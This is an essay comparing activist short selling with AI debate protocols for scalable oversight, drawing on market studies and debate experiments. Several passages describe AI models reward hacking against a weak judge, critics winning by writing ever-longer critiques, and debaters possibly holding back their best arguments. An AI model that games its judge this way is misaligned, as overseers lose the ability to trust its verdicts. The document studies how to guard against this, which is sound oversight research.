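# What short selling suggests about designing adversarial debate protocols for AI oversight

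## How short selling and AI debate work, and how they correspond

Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. AI debate is an oversight method in which models argue before a human or machine judge who could not reliably settle the question alone. Both reward someone for showing that a claim is false. A short seller who discovers that a company has invented half its customers makes money when other investors find out, and a critic model that spots the bad step in another model's proof earns reward when the judge agrees.

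Economists and accounting researchers have studied short sellers through decades of frauds, false alarms and lawsuits. AI debate was proposed in 2018, and most of the experiments on it are only a few years old. Short selling is therefore a reasonable place to look for ideas about who should speak in a debate, what they must show, how they earn their reward and who decides. But this is an argument by analogy, and findings about share prices are not evidence about language models, so any lesson tested only in markets is a guess when applied to AI.

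### A short sale in numbers

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* (2026) on short sales, a short seller usually borrows the shares from a brokerage firm. The firm takes them from its own holdings, another client's account or another lender, and charges interest on the loan. If the shares pay a dividend during the loan, the short seller also owes that amount to the lender.

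Suppose a short seller borrows 1,000 shares trading at $40, sells them at once for $40,000, and pays a borrowing fee of 10% a year, or $4,000. A year later the seller buys 1,000 shares and returns them.

- If the price is $15, the shares cost $15,000. The result is 40,000 − 15,000 − 4,000, a gain of $21,000.
- If the price is $80, the shares cost $80,000. The result is 40,000 − 80,000 − 4,000, a loss of about $44,000.

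The loss is approximate because the fee does not really stay at $4,000. As the broker Ally explains in *What does it mean to short sell a stock?*, the lender applies an annual rate to the value of the position, and the fee varies from day to day. A position that is doubling in value costs more to keep open. (A shrinking one costs less, so the gain would come out a little higher.)

A share price cannot fall below zero, so this seller can never make more than $40,000, less the fee. But the price can rise without limit, and the seller's loss rises with it. At $200 a share, the loss would be $160,000 before fees. Somebody who buys shares in the ordinary way can lose no more than they paid, while their possible gain is unlimited.

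A short seller can be right about a company and still lose because the price rises first and the seller runs out of money. US rules require a short seller's account to hold 150% of the value of the sale at the start, which here means the $40,000 of proceeds and another $20,000. If the price rises, the broker can demand more (a margin call). MFA (2025), an industry association, also lists the risk that the lender may recall the shares at any time. According to Ally, retail investors drove up the price of the video-game retailer GameStop by more than 1,600% in about fifteen days in early 2021.

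### What a short report contains

Traders often sell short to hedge other holdings or to meet a sudden demand for shares, without accusing the company of anything. Activist short sellers are the ones who resemble a debate critic. They take a short position and then publish their reasons in a short campaign, a public effort to persuade others that the company is overvalued or dishonest.

Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to activist short sellers*, collected 351 such reports on US-listed companies, published between 1996 and 2018 by 25 short sellers who had each issued more than one. Every author disclosed a short position. Of the reports, 87% raised problems with the business or its products, 65% with the accounting, 65% with disclosure and 58% with the management. Fifty-four percent alleged securities fraud outright. Fifty-five percent offered new evidence from beyond the company's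 own SEC filings, typically from private investigators or from local and foreign regulatory filings that are hard to find online.

A short seller's report is also meant to persuade. *Deploying Narrative Economics to Understand Financial Market Dynamics* (Paugam, Stolowy and Gendron) studies the rhetoric of six activist short sellers, whose reports often set off a sharp fall in the share price.

Brendel and Ryans describe a short-selling campaign as a sequence of moves. The short seller forms a view of the company from imperfect private information and publishes it. The market reacts, and the company sees the reaction and decides whether to respond. Later events (a restatement of the accounts, an SEC enforcement action, removal from the stock exchange) give some indication of who was right. In their sample, the target's shares fell an average of 17%, relative to what the market would predict,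 from the day before publication to 60 days after. Only 31% of companies responded. Most of those issued a denial, a few sued or threatened to sue, and a few hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The authors expect most reports to be broadly accurate, because a short seller with a good record moves prices more the next time. But the theory they draw on also predicts some deliberate falsehoods, since an activist with a reputation can profit from a false report that damages it only slightly. In the extreme case, called short-and-distort, a seller shorts a company, spreads false bad news about it, and buys back the shares before the price recovers. US law prohibits this, and a seller who publishes false statements also risks a defamation suit.

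### The 2018 debate proposal

Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate their answers, then making highly rated answers more likely. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far people can help. People can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise good performance on others that they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. In a third group, people cannot assess an answer even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to notice.

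Their remedy is to have a second AI system point out the flaw. The objection may itself be mistaken, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer the reply. The result is a game:

1. Two agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
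5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

In their example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. An agent that switches its answer partway through, say from Alaska to Hawaii, concedes. The judge has to consider only this one line of dispute, not every merit of every destination, and if both agents are strong, that line decides the answer.

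The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. Where the claim holds, they hope the game settles into a state where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because any lie would let the opponent win.

They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast program H that checks a statement about a question q. With no help, H can settle only problems that are easy to solve. If one agent may supply a piece of evidence x, then H can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check:

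∃x H(q, x)

Now add a critic who may give any reply y. The first agent wins only with an x that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow as a power of the question's length, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows as a power of the question's length, however long it takes.

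Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose an agent states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and the judge cannot recount them. The agent must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false. The critic names that half, the agent splits it again, and they repeat this until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. This takes about as many rounds as the original number has binary digits. However, the critic has to know at every step which half is wrong, and the theorem assumes agents with unlimited computing power.

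Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the image, but the judge, an image classifier, did not. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. When shown six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time otherwise. The liar could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not fake one, and Irving and colleagues say explicitly that debate requires agents to be unable to falsify what they reveal.

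Later work often has a proposer produce and defend an answer, and a critic assess or attack it. This resembles short selling more than the symmetrical game does, since a short seller does not publish a rival set of accounts. The rules differ between experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) splits a fixed reward, so if six of a judge's eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The version in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win. A short seller can similarly choose not to trade against a company that looks sound.

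### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who does well after a debate might have done just as well after hearing only one side. To measure what the critic adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no critic replies.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced this baseline in a study with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about long science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. In consultancy, a single expert argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the judge could ask questions. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Bowman, one of the study's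 authors, said in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that debates were shorter because a judge with only a consultant has to look for every consideration the consultant might have left out.

The coin toss deliberately models a bad case. If human raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound right, and the forced liar represents such a model. But the coin toss also makes consultancy rather easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Their language-model judges believed the consultant just as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Open consultancy is a fairer test of a critic, and it is also closer to the usual situation of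 a company that no short seller is watching.

### One verdict, or thousands

Debate can be used to answer a single question or to train a model, and evidence for one use does not automatically support the other. In the first use, someone with a hard question runs one debate, reads it and reaches a verdict. In the second, a developer runs thousands of debates and uses the verdicts as reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and shifts towards those that score well. The 2018 proposal is for training. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without needing a debate.

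Most experiments have tested the first use. Kenton and colleagues (2024) prompted existing models to debate, as a stand-in for training them to. Elasky and colleagues also did no training, but they scored the judge's verdicts as if they were reward labels. They point out that accepting a bad answer does more damage in training than rejecting a good one, because rejection only withholds a reward, while acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate training, including that the models had learned to debate well and had not held back their best arguments. The closest market equivalent to training is deterrence. A short report corrects one company's share price, but managers who expect such reports have a reason to keep their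 accounts honest.

Training also creates a risk of reward hacking, which hardly arises with a single verdict. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking roughly as earning high reward by exploiting weaknesses in how work is scored, without doing the task the designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flaw in the reward itself, where the system follows the scoring rules to the letter but defeats their purpose, from a loophole in the environment, such as a bug that lets the system skip the challenge. When a judge gives the score, the weakness is whatever the judge reliably gets wrong. If the judge likes confident, detailed answers, the model will learn to give more of them, whether or not they are true, and it will match the judge's preferences more closely as training continues.

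Kenton and colleagues observed this in a 2026 experiment. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as judge, and held back the correct answers for measurement. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse and the judge became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers directly. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near the peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key cannot know when to stop training.

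A critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs of the same experiment, which had no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. This is judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that learn to play on people's existing beliefs and biases. Short-and-distort campaigns exploit investors in much the same way.

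### The correspondence

| Securities market | AI debate | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Management, which publishes the accounts and defends them | Proposer | Good |
| Short seller | Critic | Weak on independence: the critic is often a copy of the proposer |
| Investors or regulators | Judge | Weak: investors are many and risk their own money |
| Fall in the share price | Verdict against the proposer | Good: each pays the critic, right or wrong |
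| Later restatement or conviction | Ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the judge | Weak: it comes late, or never |

The last two rows are easy to run together, and the American conglomerate General Electric shows why they should stay apart. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos published a report accusing the company of accounting fraud. The shares fell 11% that day, the company issued a rebuttal, and the price recovered. Anyone reading the price as a verdict would have concluded that Markopolos had lost. Yet the SEC investigated, and in December 2020, as Brendel and Ryans recount, General Electric agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges over violations related to issues in the report. (That is not the same as proving everything Markopolos had alleged.)

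Even when investors come to accept a short seller's view, they can take months to do so. Han and Lopez-Lira (2021), in *Textual Analysis of Short-seller Research Reports*, find an average abnormal fall in share price of 4.9% on the day of publication and a further 18% over the next twelve months. An experimenter who treated the first day's price as the verdict would have missed most of the effect.

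Three features of short selling look worth carrying over into debate. The first is checkable facts. The better short reports give readers facts they can look up for themselves, and a debate protocol can likewise require quotations, runnable code or links to sources. The second is a reward for being right. A short seller loses money if the share price rises, although this ties the reward to the price rather than to whether the accusation is true. The third is protection for critics. Companies sue short sellers and lenders recall the shares they have borrowed, so without protection there would be few short sellers. An AI critic doesn't face lawsuits, but its developer can weaken it in other ways, for instance by building it from the same model as the proposer or by limiting what it may say.

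Short selling and AI debate share two difficulties. The first is that the judge may defer to whichever party seems more expert without checking anything. In two of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic did not help, and the judges tended to summarise its objection as testimony instead of verifying it as a claim. The second is that refuting a false claim can take far more work than making it. Setting up a chain of shell companies can be much easier than tracing the money through it, and writing a long false proof can be much easier than finding the error. The worst case is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw even a critic as capable as its author cannot find with reasonable effort. Buhl and colleagues make the absence of such arguments one of the key assumptions of their case for debate training.

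## Deciding whether a motivated critic will find what others miss

Using a critic means that someone has to run it and the judge has to read what it writes, and it may mislead the judge. A designer therefore needs some reason to believe that it will catch errors the judge would otherwise miss. Securities markets provide only unclear evidence about this, because nobody knows how many frauds went unnoticed. Researchers can measure it much better in AI experiments, because they can choose problems with known answers.

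### Short interest before a fraud comes out

Short sellers can trade on a suspicion without telling anyone, so researchers have to infer their suspicions from short interest, the share of a company's stock that is currently sold short. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, did this for companies that the SEC later disciplined for misrepresenting their accounts. Traders short some kinds of company more heavily than others, whether or not their accounts are accurate. So Karpoff and Lou estimated how much short interest each company would normally attract, given characteristics such as size and recent returns, and treated the excess as abnormal.

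Abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of a company's misconduct, and it rose more when the misconduct was severe. Misconduct also came to light sooner at companies with more short selling.

So some traders had noticed something, but it's less clear whether they sped up the discovery, because a clumsy fraud will probably both attract short sellers and fall apart quickly. The sample also includes only companies that got into trouble, so we can't use the rise in short selling before exposure to judge how often short sellers bet just as heavily against honest companies. Similarly, we can't judge an AI critic only by how many wrong answers it objects to, because a critic that objected to every answer would object to all the wrong ones too.

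### Who exposes frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each fraud they studied. They started with 2,171 securities class actions filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept the suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped those that courts had dismissed, those that settled for less than $3 million and a few other kinds. This left 216 alleged frauds ("alleged" because such suits almost always settle without an admission). They read about 800 news articles on each one. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower.

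Management or the board revealed 74 of the 216 cases. Of the other 142, short sellers exposed 5, or 3.5%.

That figure is probably too low, since a short seller gains nothing by taking the credit and risks being sued or cut off from information. Dyck and colleagues therefore reassigned a case to a short seller if average short interest in the three months before the fraud came out was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year. (The note to their table instead describes the comparison period as a three-month average.) This moved 17 cases, ten of which they had first credited to the company itself, and brought the short sellers' total to 22 of 152 externally detected cases, or 14.5%.

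The rule is generous to short sellers, because a jump in short interest shows only that somebody was betting on bad news, and that person may have been acting on a rumour about what an employee or analyst was about to reveal. Even by this count, others exposed about six frauds in seven. Employees exposed the largest share, 17.1%. Analysts exposed 13.8%, the media and non-financial regulators 13.2% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 6.6%.

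Short sellers have a very strong motive to expose fraud, yet they don't do better at it, which Dyck and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of getting information. Employees come across the evidence while doing their jobs, and an industry regulator may find it while investigating something unrelated to the accounts. A short seller has to infer the fraud from financial reports and industry trends. In Dyck and colleagues' statistical model, potential whistleblowers without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the model gave more weight to the frauds with the largest settlements and fines, perhaps because a large enough reward makes a difficult search worthwhile.

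In the same model, a financial reward also raised the chance of exposing a fraud by 23 percentage points. The clearest case is American healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. A person who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample and 14% of those in other industries. The healthcare employees had both easy access to information and the prospect of a large reward.

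This evidence excludes frauds that nobody discovered and those that a company's own controls stopped early. If short sellers are especially good at finding frauds that would otherwise stay hidden, the 14.5% figure understates their contribution, because some of those cases would not be in the sample without them. If everyone misses the same well-hidden frauds, the sample makes every kind of detector look more effective than it is.

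This suggests that a debate designer should give the critic access to information as well as a reason to look for errors. A critic that sees only the finished answer is in roughly the short seller's position. One that can also read the proposer's working notes, files and tool records is closer to the employee's. The evidence for this comes mainly from markets. Some early debate experiments gave debaters privileged access, such as to a story the judge could not read, but both debaters had it, so it was an advantage only over the judge.

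### What happened when short selling became easier

Studies of past frauds cannot show what would have happened with fewer short sellers, but a regulatory trial came closer. From 2005 to 2007, under Regulation SHO, the SEC lifted restrictions that made it harder to short a stock while its price was falling. It did this for about a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. The SEC chose these companies more or less arbitrarily, so researchers can attribute later differences between them and the rest of the index to easier short selling.

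*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) compared the two groups. During the pilot, the companies that had become easier to short showed fewer signs of manipulating their reported earnings, such as narrowly beating their earnings targets. These signs returned to their earlier levels when the pilot ended. Frauds that had begun before the pilot were also more likely to be discovered at these companies.

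If both results hold, the prospect of a critic changes behaviour, which would be useful for training a model through debate. Having a critic present would also help people reach a single verdict, because it helps to uncover errors already made.

Unfortunately, many researchers have used the same pilot. If sixty of them each test an outcome the pilot did not affect, at the usual 5% threshold, about three will find an effect by luck, and those three are the most likely to be published. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) count 87 papers that have used the pilot, known as Regulation SHO. Heath and colleagues criticised this reuse in 2023. In Gao and Xiao's summary, they argued that the statistical bar for a new finding should rise with the number of outcomes already tested on the same event.

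Gao and Xiao then had AI agents re-estimate published claims from thirteen such experiments. For each claim, the agents typically ran a grid of about 190 versions of the analysis, varying choices that careful researchers might reasonably make differently, such as which companies to include or how to define the outcome. A version counted as supporting the claim if the effect had the published direction and a p-value below 0.10. Across 39 claims based on Regulation SHO, an average of 21% of versions supported the claim, compared with 25% across all the experiments.

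Chance alone would produce about 5%, so 21% is low but above chance. It doesn't mean that four in five claims are false, because a real effect can lose significance when an analyst makes a noisier choice, and for most papers the agents had to rebuild the data without the original files. Gao and Xiao found that claims about an event's most direct effects held up in far more versions (65% on average) than claims about effects one step further away (26%), although only eight claims were of the direct kind. Regulation SHO's direct effect is on short selling or the threat of it, and its effect on how a company keeps its books is at least one step further away. The average can't settle whether Fang and colleagues' results are right, but it is a reason to treat them as tentative.

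### Five tests of an AI critic

An AI developer can run a better-controlled trial than the SEC could, because the same judge can assess the same answer with and without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues did this with 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it exactly matched the correct grid. In each of five pairings, two copies of a stronger model served as proposer and critic, and a weaker model as judge. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no secret evidence to reveal and could help only by noticing something the judge had missed.

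They scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. F1 measures how well a judge identifies one kind of answer, counting both the ones it misses and the ones it wrongly includes. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Suppose that 74 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves all 100 is accurate 74% of the time but catches none of the wrong answers. It scores 0.85 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.43. Suppose another judge rejects 13 of the 26 wrong answers but also rejects 4 right ones. Its accuracy is 83%, only nine points higher, but its macro-F1 is about 0.75.

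The table shows the results in percentage points of macro-F1. The critic–judge gap is how much better the critic is than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The gaps are approximate and follow from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues publish.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Critic–judge gap | Gain from critic's first message | Gain of full debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
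|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +19 | +18.5 | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +16 | +17.7 | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +12 | +14.0 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | +1 | +2.3 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | −6 | −1.6 | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings. In the last two, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero, and the experiment was large enough to rule out gains above about three to five points.

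*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a problem on which the critic changed the judge's verdict. The task was to construct a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial case, found that they worked, and approved the program. With a critic, the judge was told the correct lower limit and derived it for itself. It then tried three nodes with a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

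The critic only had to make one small claim that the judge could check, so it did not have to write a correct program and the judge did not have to become an expert programmer.

### What predicted success

The models were better at checking answers than producing them. They solved 60 to 74% of the problems but correctly assessed 76 to 91% of proposed answers. This was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so the ease of checking can't explain why critics helped in some pairings and not others.

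The critic–judge gap did separate the successful pairings from the others. It is wide in the three that succeeded and close to zero or negative in the other two. Ranking the five pairings by this gap also ranks them by the gain from the critic's first message. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge was already better than the critic, so it had little to learn from the critic.

This is partly arithmetic. A judge that always copied the critic's verdict would get the critic's score, so its gain would equal the gap. The judges in the three successful pairings finished within three points of their critics. We can't tell from the scores alone whether they checked the critics' objections or just went along with them.

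Elasky and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus, read the transcripts and record whether the judge had checked the answer itself, for example by tracing the code or rederiving the rule. The last column of the table shows how often judges did this when their verdicts were correct. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always checked, with or without a critic. In the gpt-oss pairing, the rate fell from 82% to 31% when a critic took part, and to 16% when the judge saw only the critic's first message. In the smaller Qwen pairing, it fell from 67% to 53%, and to 25% with the first message alone.

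One of the gpt-oss failures is rather painful to read. The program gave the right result for every *n* of 1 or more, but for *n* = 0 it printed 4 where the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to the case of *n* = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, including a row for a special rule about zero that the program does not contain, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence. (The critic had also misstated what the program would print, which cannot have helped.)

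The checking rates are less reliable than the scores. For the code problems, each rate is based on 51 to 89 transcripts. Nobody has compared the reviewer's labels with a human's, and the reviewer is from the same model family as one of the judges. Still, the fall from 82% to 16% is too large for any of these weaknesses to explain.

Elasky and colleagues argue that the critic must be better than the judge and that the judge must check what the critic says. Their experiment can't show which condition matters more, because in each of the five pairings either both conditions held or both failed. Nobody has yet observed, in this setup, a much better critic paired with a judge that accepts everything the critic says. Such a judge should do well in a one-off test, since copying a better classifier is a decent strategy. The danger would come later, if training taught the critic to exploit the judge's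 trust.

### How much the critics missed

Nobody can calculate what share of all corporate frauds short sellers overlook, but the published error rates for these AI critics show what share of wrong answers they missed. The Gemini critic endorsed about 22% of the wrong answers it saw, the larger Qwen critic 27%, the smaller Qwen critic 37%, Opus 51% and gpt-oss 53%. The critics wrongly objected to correct answers much less often, at rates of 1 to 5% in four pairings and 16% in the smaller Qwen one.

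Even the best of these critics missed more than a fifth of errors. The transcript review found that critics that missed an error had usually accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer within it. False objections on code tended to come from tracing the program incorrectly. In one case, the critic skipped a line that updated a counter, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out.

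Debate helped a lot in the Opus pairing even though the critic missed half the errors, mainly because Opus 4.5, judging alone, rejected many correct solutions to puzzles that it could not solve itself. When it could see the critic's assessment, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct answers. A critic that is free to agree can therefore help by confirming good work. Short sellers can't really do the same, because other investors learn very little when a short seller stays away from a stock.

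Compared with consultancy, though, all three successful pairings improved mainly by approving fewer wrong answers. As a share of all verdicts, wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed.

### A better judge, or more debate?

A developer might get the same benefit by spending the money elsewhere. Elasky and colleagues tried several alternatives, mostly with the larger Qwen pairing on code.

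They first added a second consultant, which also generated and defended its own answer rather than criticizing the first consultant's. This used roughly as much compute as a debate, but the judge did not detectably improve in the larger Qwen pairing and did worse in the smaller one.

Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model raised macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.80 when there was no critic, and reduced debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3. But giving the 35B judge a critic's first message helped more, raising its score to 0.85. The 122B judge also scored 0.85 with the critic's message, so upgrading the judge didn't improve the score when the critic's message was available.

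The wording of the judge's instructions mattered a good deal. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests, which led the weaker judge to reject correct programs when it had no critic to consult. A simpler prompt improved consultancy and cut the advantage of debate to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure for that pairing. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. But the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, apparently in part because that judge had relied on the longer instructions to format its verdicts.

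More turns of debate did not measurably improve the verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges who read the full debate agreed with those who read only the critic's first message in 94 to 99% of cases, and their macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, with no gain in macro-F1. For the Opus pairing, the full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle and the short version about $0.76.

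This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 proposal, in which each new turn lets the judge settle harder questions. The reason may be that these problems are small enough for one good objection to decide them. A dispute over a count of prime numbers needs many rounds because each round only narrows the disagreement, whereas a dispute over whether a program is correct ends once someone finds an input that makes it fail. Elasky and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single verdicts, since later speeches might still be useful in training.

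### An audit before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for the two conditions before relying on debate for a new kind of task. Their advice, with some details filled in from the experiment, amounts to this procedure:

1. Collect a sample of the tasks in question with correct answers that can be trusted.
2. Let the proposer answer them. Ask the judge, alone, to mark each answer right or wrong, and ask the critic to do the same. Compute macro-F1 for both. If the critic is no better than the judge, stop.
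3. Run short debates, with one message from the critic, and see whether the judge's score rises towards the critic's.
4. Read some of the transcripts to find out whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only repeats them.

Labeling answers correctly is hard, and an audit that relies on wrong labels could reject a good critic. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate seemed to make judges endorse wrong answers 90% of the time, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which had marked reasonable programs as failures. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

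The sample also has to be big enough. With 120 logic puzzles, the 14-point gain in the Gemini pairing had a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 23 points, so a sample that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

Planting false objections would be a useful addition. If a judge rejects them and accepts the real ones, it is probably checking the objections. If it accepts both, its good score depends entirely on the critic's quality and honesty. This would also help separate the two conditions that were confounded in the five pairings.

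Five pairings is a small sample for drawing a rule. Elasky and colleagues call the critic–judge gap a hypothesis that fits their experiments, and they note that the three pairings where debate worked were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. A developer would also have to repeat the audit whenever the models change, and they change quickly. The agents that Gao and Xiao used later the same year already ran on Opus 5.5. Finally, the audit works only on tasks with known answers, but debate is most needed on tasks without them. The audit could therefore pass a critic on programming problems without revealing that it would miss the hidden flaw in a research plan.

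## Making disputed claims checkable

A critic that finds a real error still has to convince a judge who may know less than either debater. That is easier when the objection concerns something the judge can look up, count or run. Some short sellers offer evidence that others can check and some offer only an opinion, so researchers can compare how the two kinds of campaign turned out.

### Specific allegations and verifiable ones

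In *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds*, Appel and Fos (2023) collected 323 campaigns that 53 hedge funds announced between 1996 and 2019. From 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after it, the target's shares fell by an average of about 7% relative to the prediction of a standard model of share returns. After 100 days the average fall had grown to about 10%.

In 73% of the campaigns, the fund named a particular problem, such as a defective product or false accounts. In the rest, it only disclosed its position or argued that the shares were too expensive. Share prices fell by an average of about 8% after specific allegations and 3% after general ones. The difference was mostly not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that investors respond to specifics. Only 81 general campaigns had usable price data, and their average fall ranged from about 1% to 6%, depending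 on the model of returns. In *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds*, an earlier version of the study with 252 campaigns, Appel and Fos (2020) were more confident that the specific allegations caused the price falls.

An allegation can be specific and still impossible to check. "This company will lose customers to a rival" is fairly specific, but nobody can confirm or refute it when it is made. Appel and Fos therefore also recorded whether each allegation was verifiable, meaning that proof for or against it existed at the time, at least hypothetically. That proof could be in the company's internal books, which outsiders couldn't see. About 23% of the campaigns they examined for this purpose met the definition. They then searched news and financial reports for later events that bore out the allegations, excluding general claims of overvaluation, and found such events for 34% of campaigns.

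Among 171 campaigns, later events were about 24 percentage points more likely to confirm an allegation if it was verifiable (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 40 points). Given the overall confirmation rate, this implies that about half of the verifiable allegations were confirmed, compared with a little under 30% of the others. The type of accusation made no detectable difference to whether it was confirmed.

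Investors don't seem to have made much use of verifiability, since Appel and Fos found no strong evidence that prices fell further when an allegation was verifiable. Prices did fall about 7 points further when a major news outlet covered the campaign, although events were no more likely to confirm those campaigns. If AI judges behave similarly, making an objection checkable won't help unless the protocol also ensures that somebody checks it.

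An allegation classed as "later confirmed" may still be false, as Appel and Fos acknowledge. In 2012 the investor Bill Ackman called Herbalife a pyramid scheme. Herbalife eventually agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled consumers, but the Federal Trade Commission stopped short of calling it a pyramid scheme. Appel and Fos counted Ackman's campaign as a success. They also counted a campaign in which a fund alleged that Adeptus Health faced saturated markets and dissatisfied customers. Adeptus's chief executive lost his job that year and the company filed for bankruptcy the next, but both events could have had other causes. Some true allegations are probably missed too, because an allegation remains unconfirmed if no regulator investigates it and no insider talks.

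This makes the 24-point difference harder to interpret. Because somebody may eventually find proof where it exists, true allegations that are verifiable should be confirmed more often than true allegations that are not, even if short sellers are equally accurate about both. Appel and Fos reply that the link isn't automatic, because events sometimes confirm an unverifiable allegation. One fund warned that the chip company EZchip was vulnerable to competition, and six months later its shares fell 18% when Cisco announced a new processor. This shows that unverifiable allegations can be confirmed, but not that they are as likely to be confirmed as verifiable ones. The evidence that verifiable allegations are settled more often is better than the evidence that they are more often true. Being settled more often would still be useful in debate, because a judge needs disputes that can be settled.

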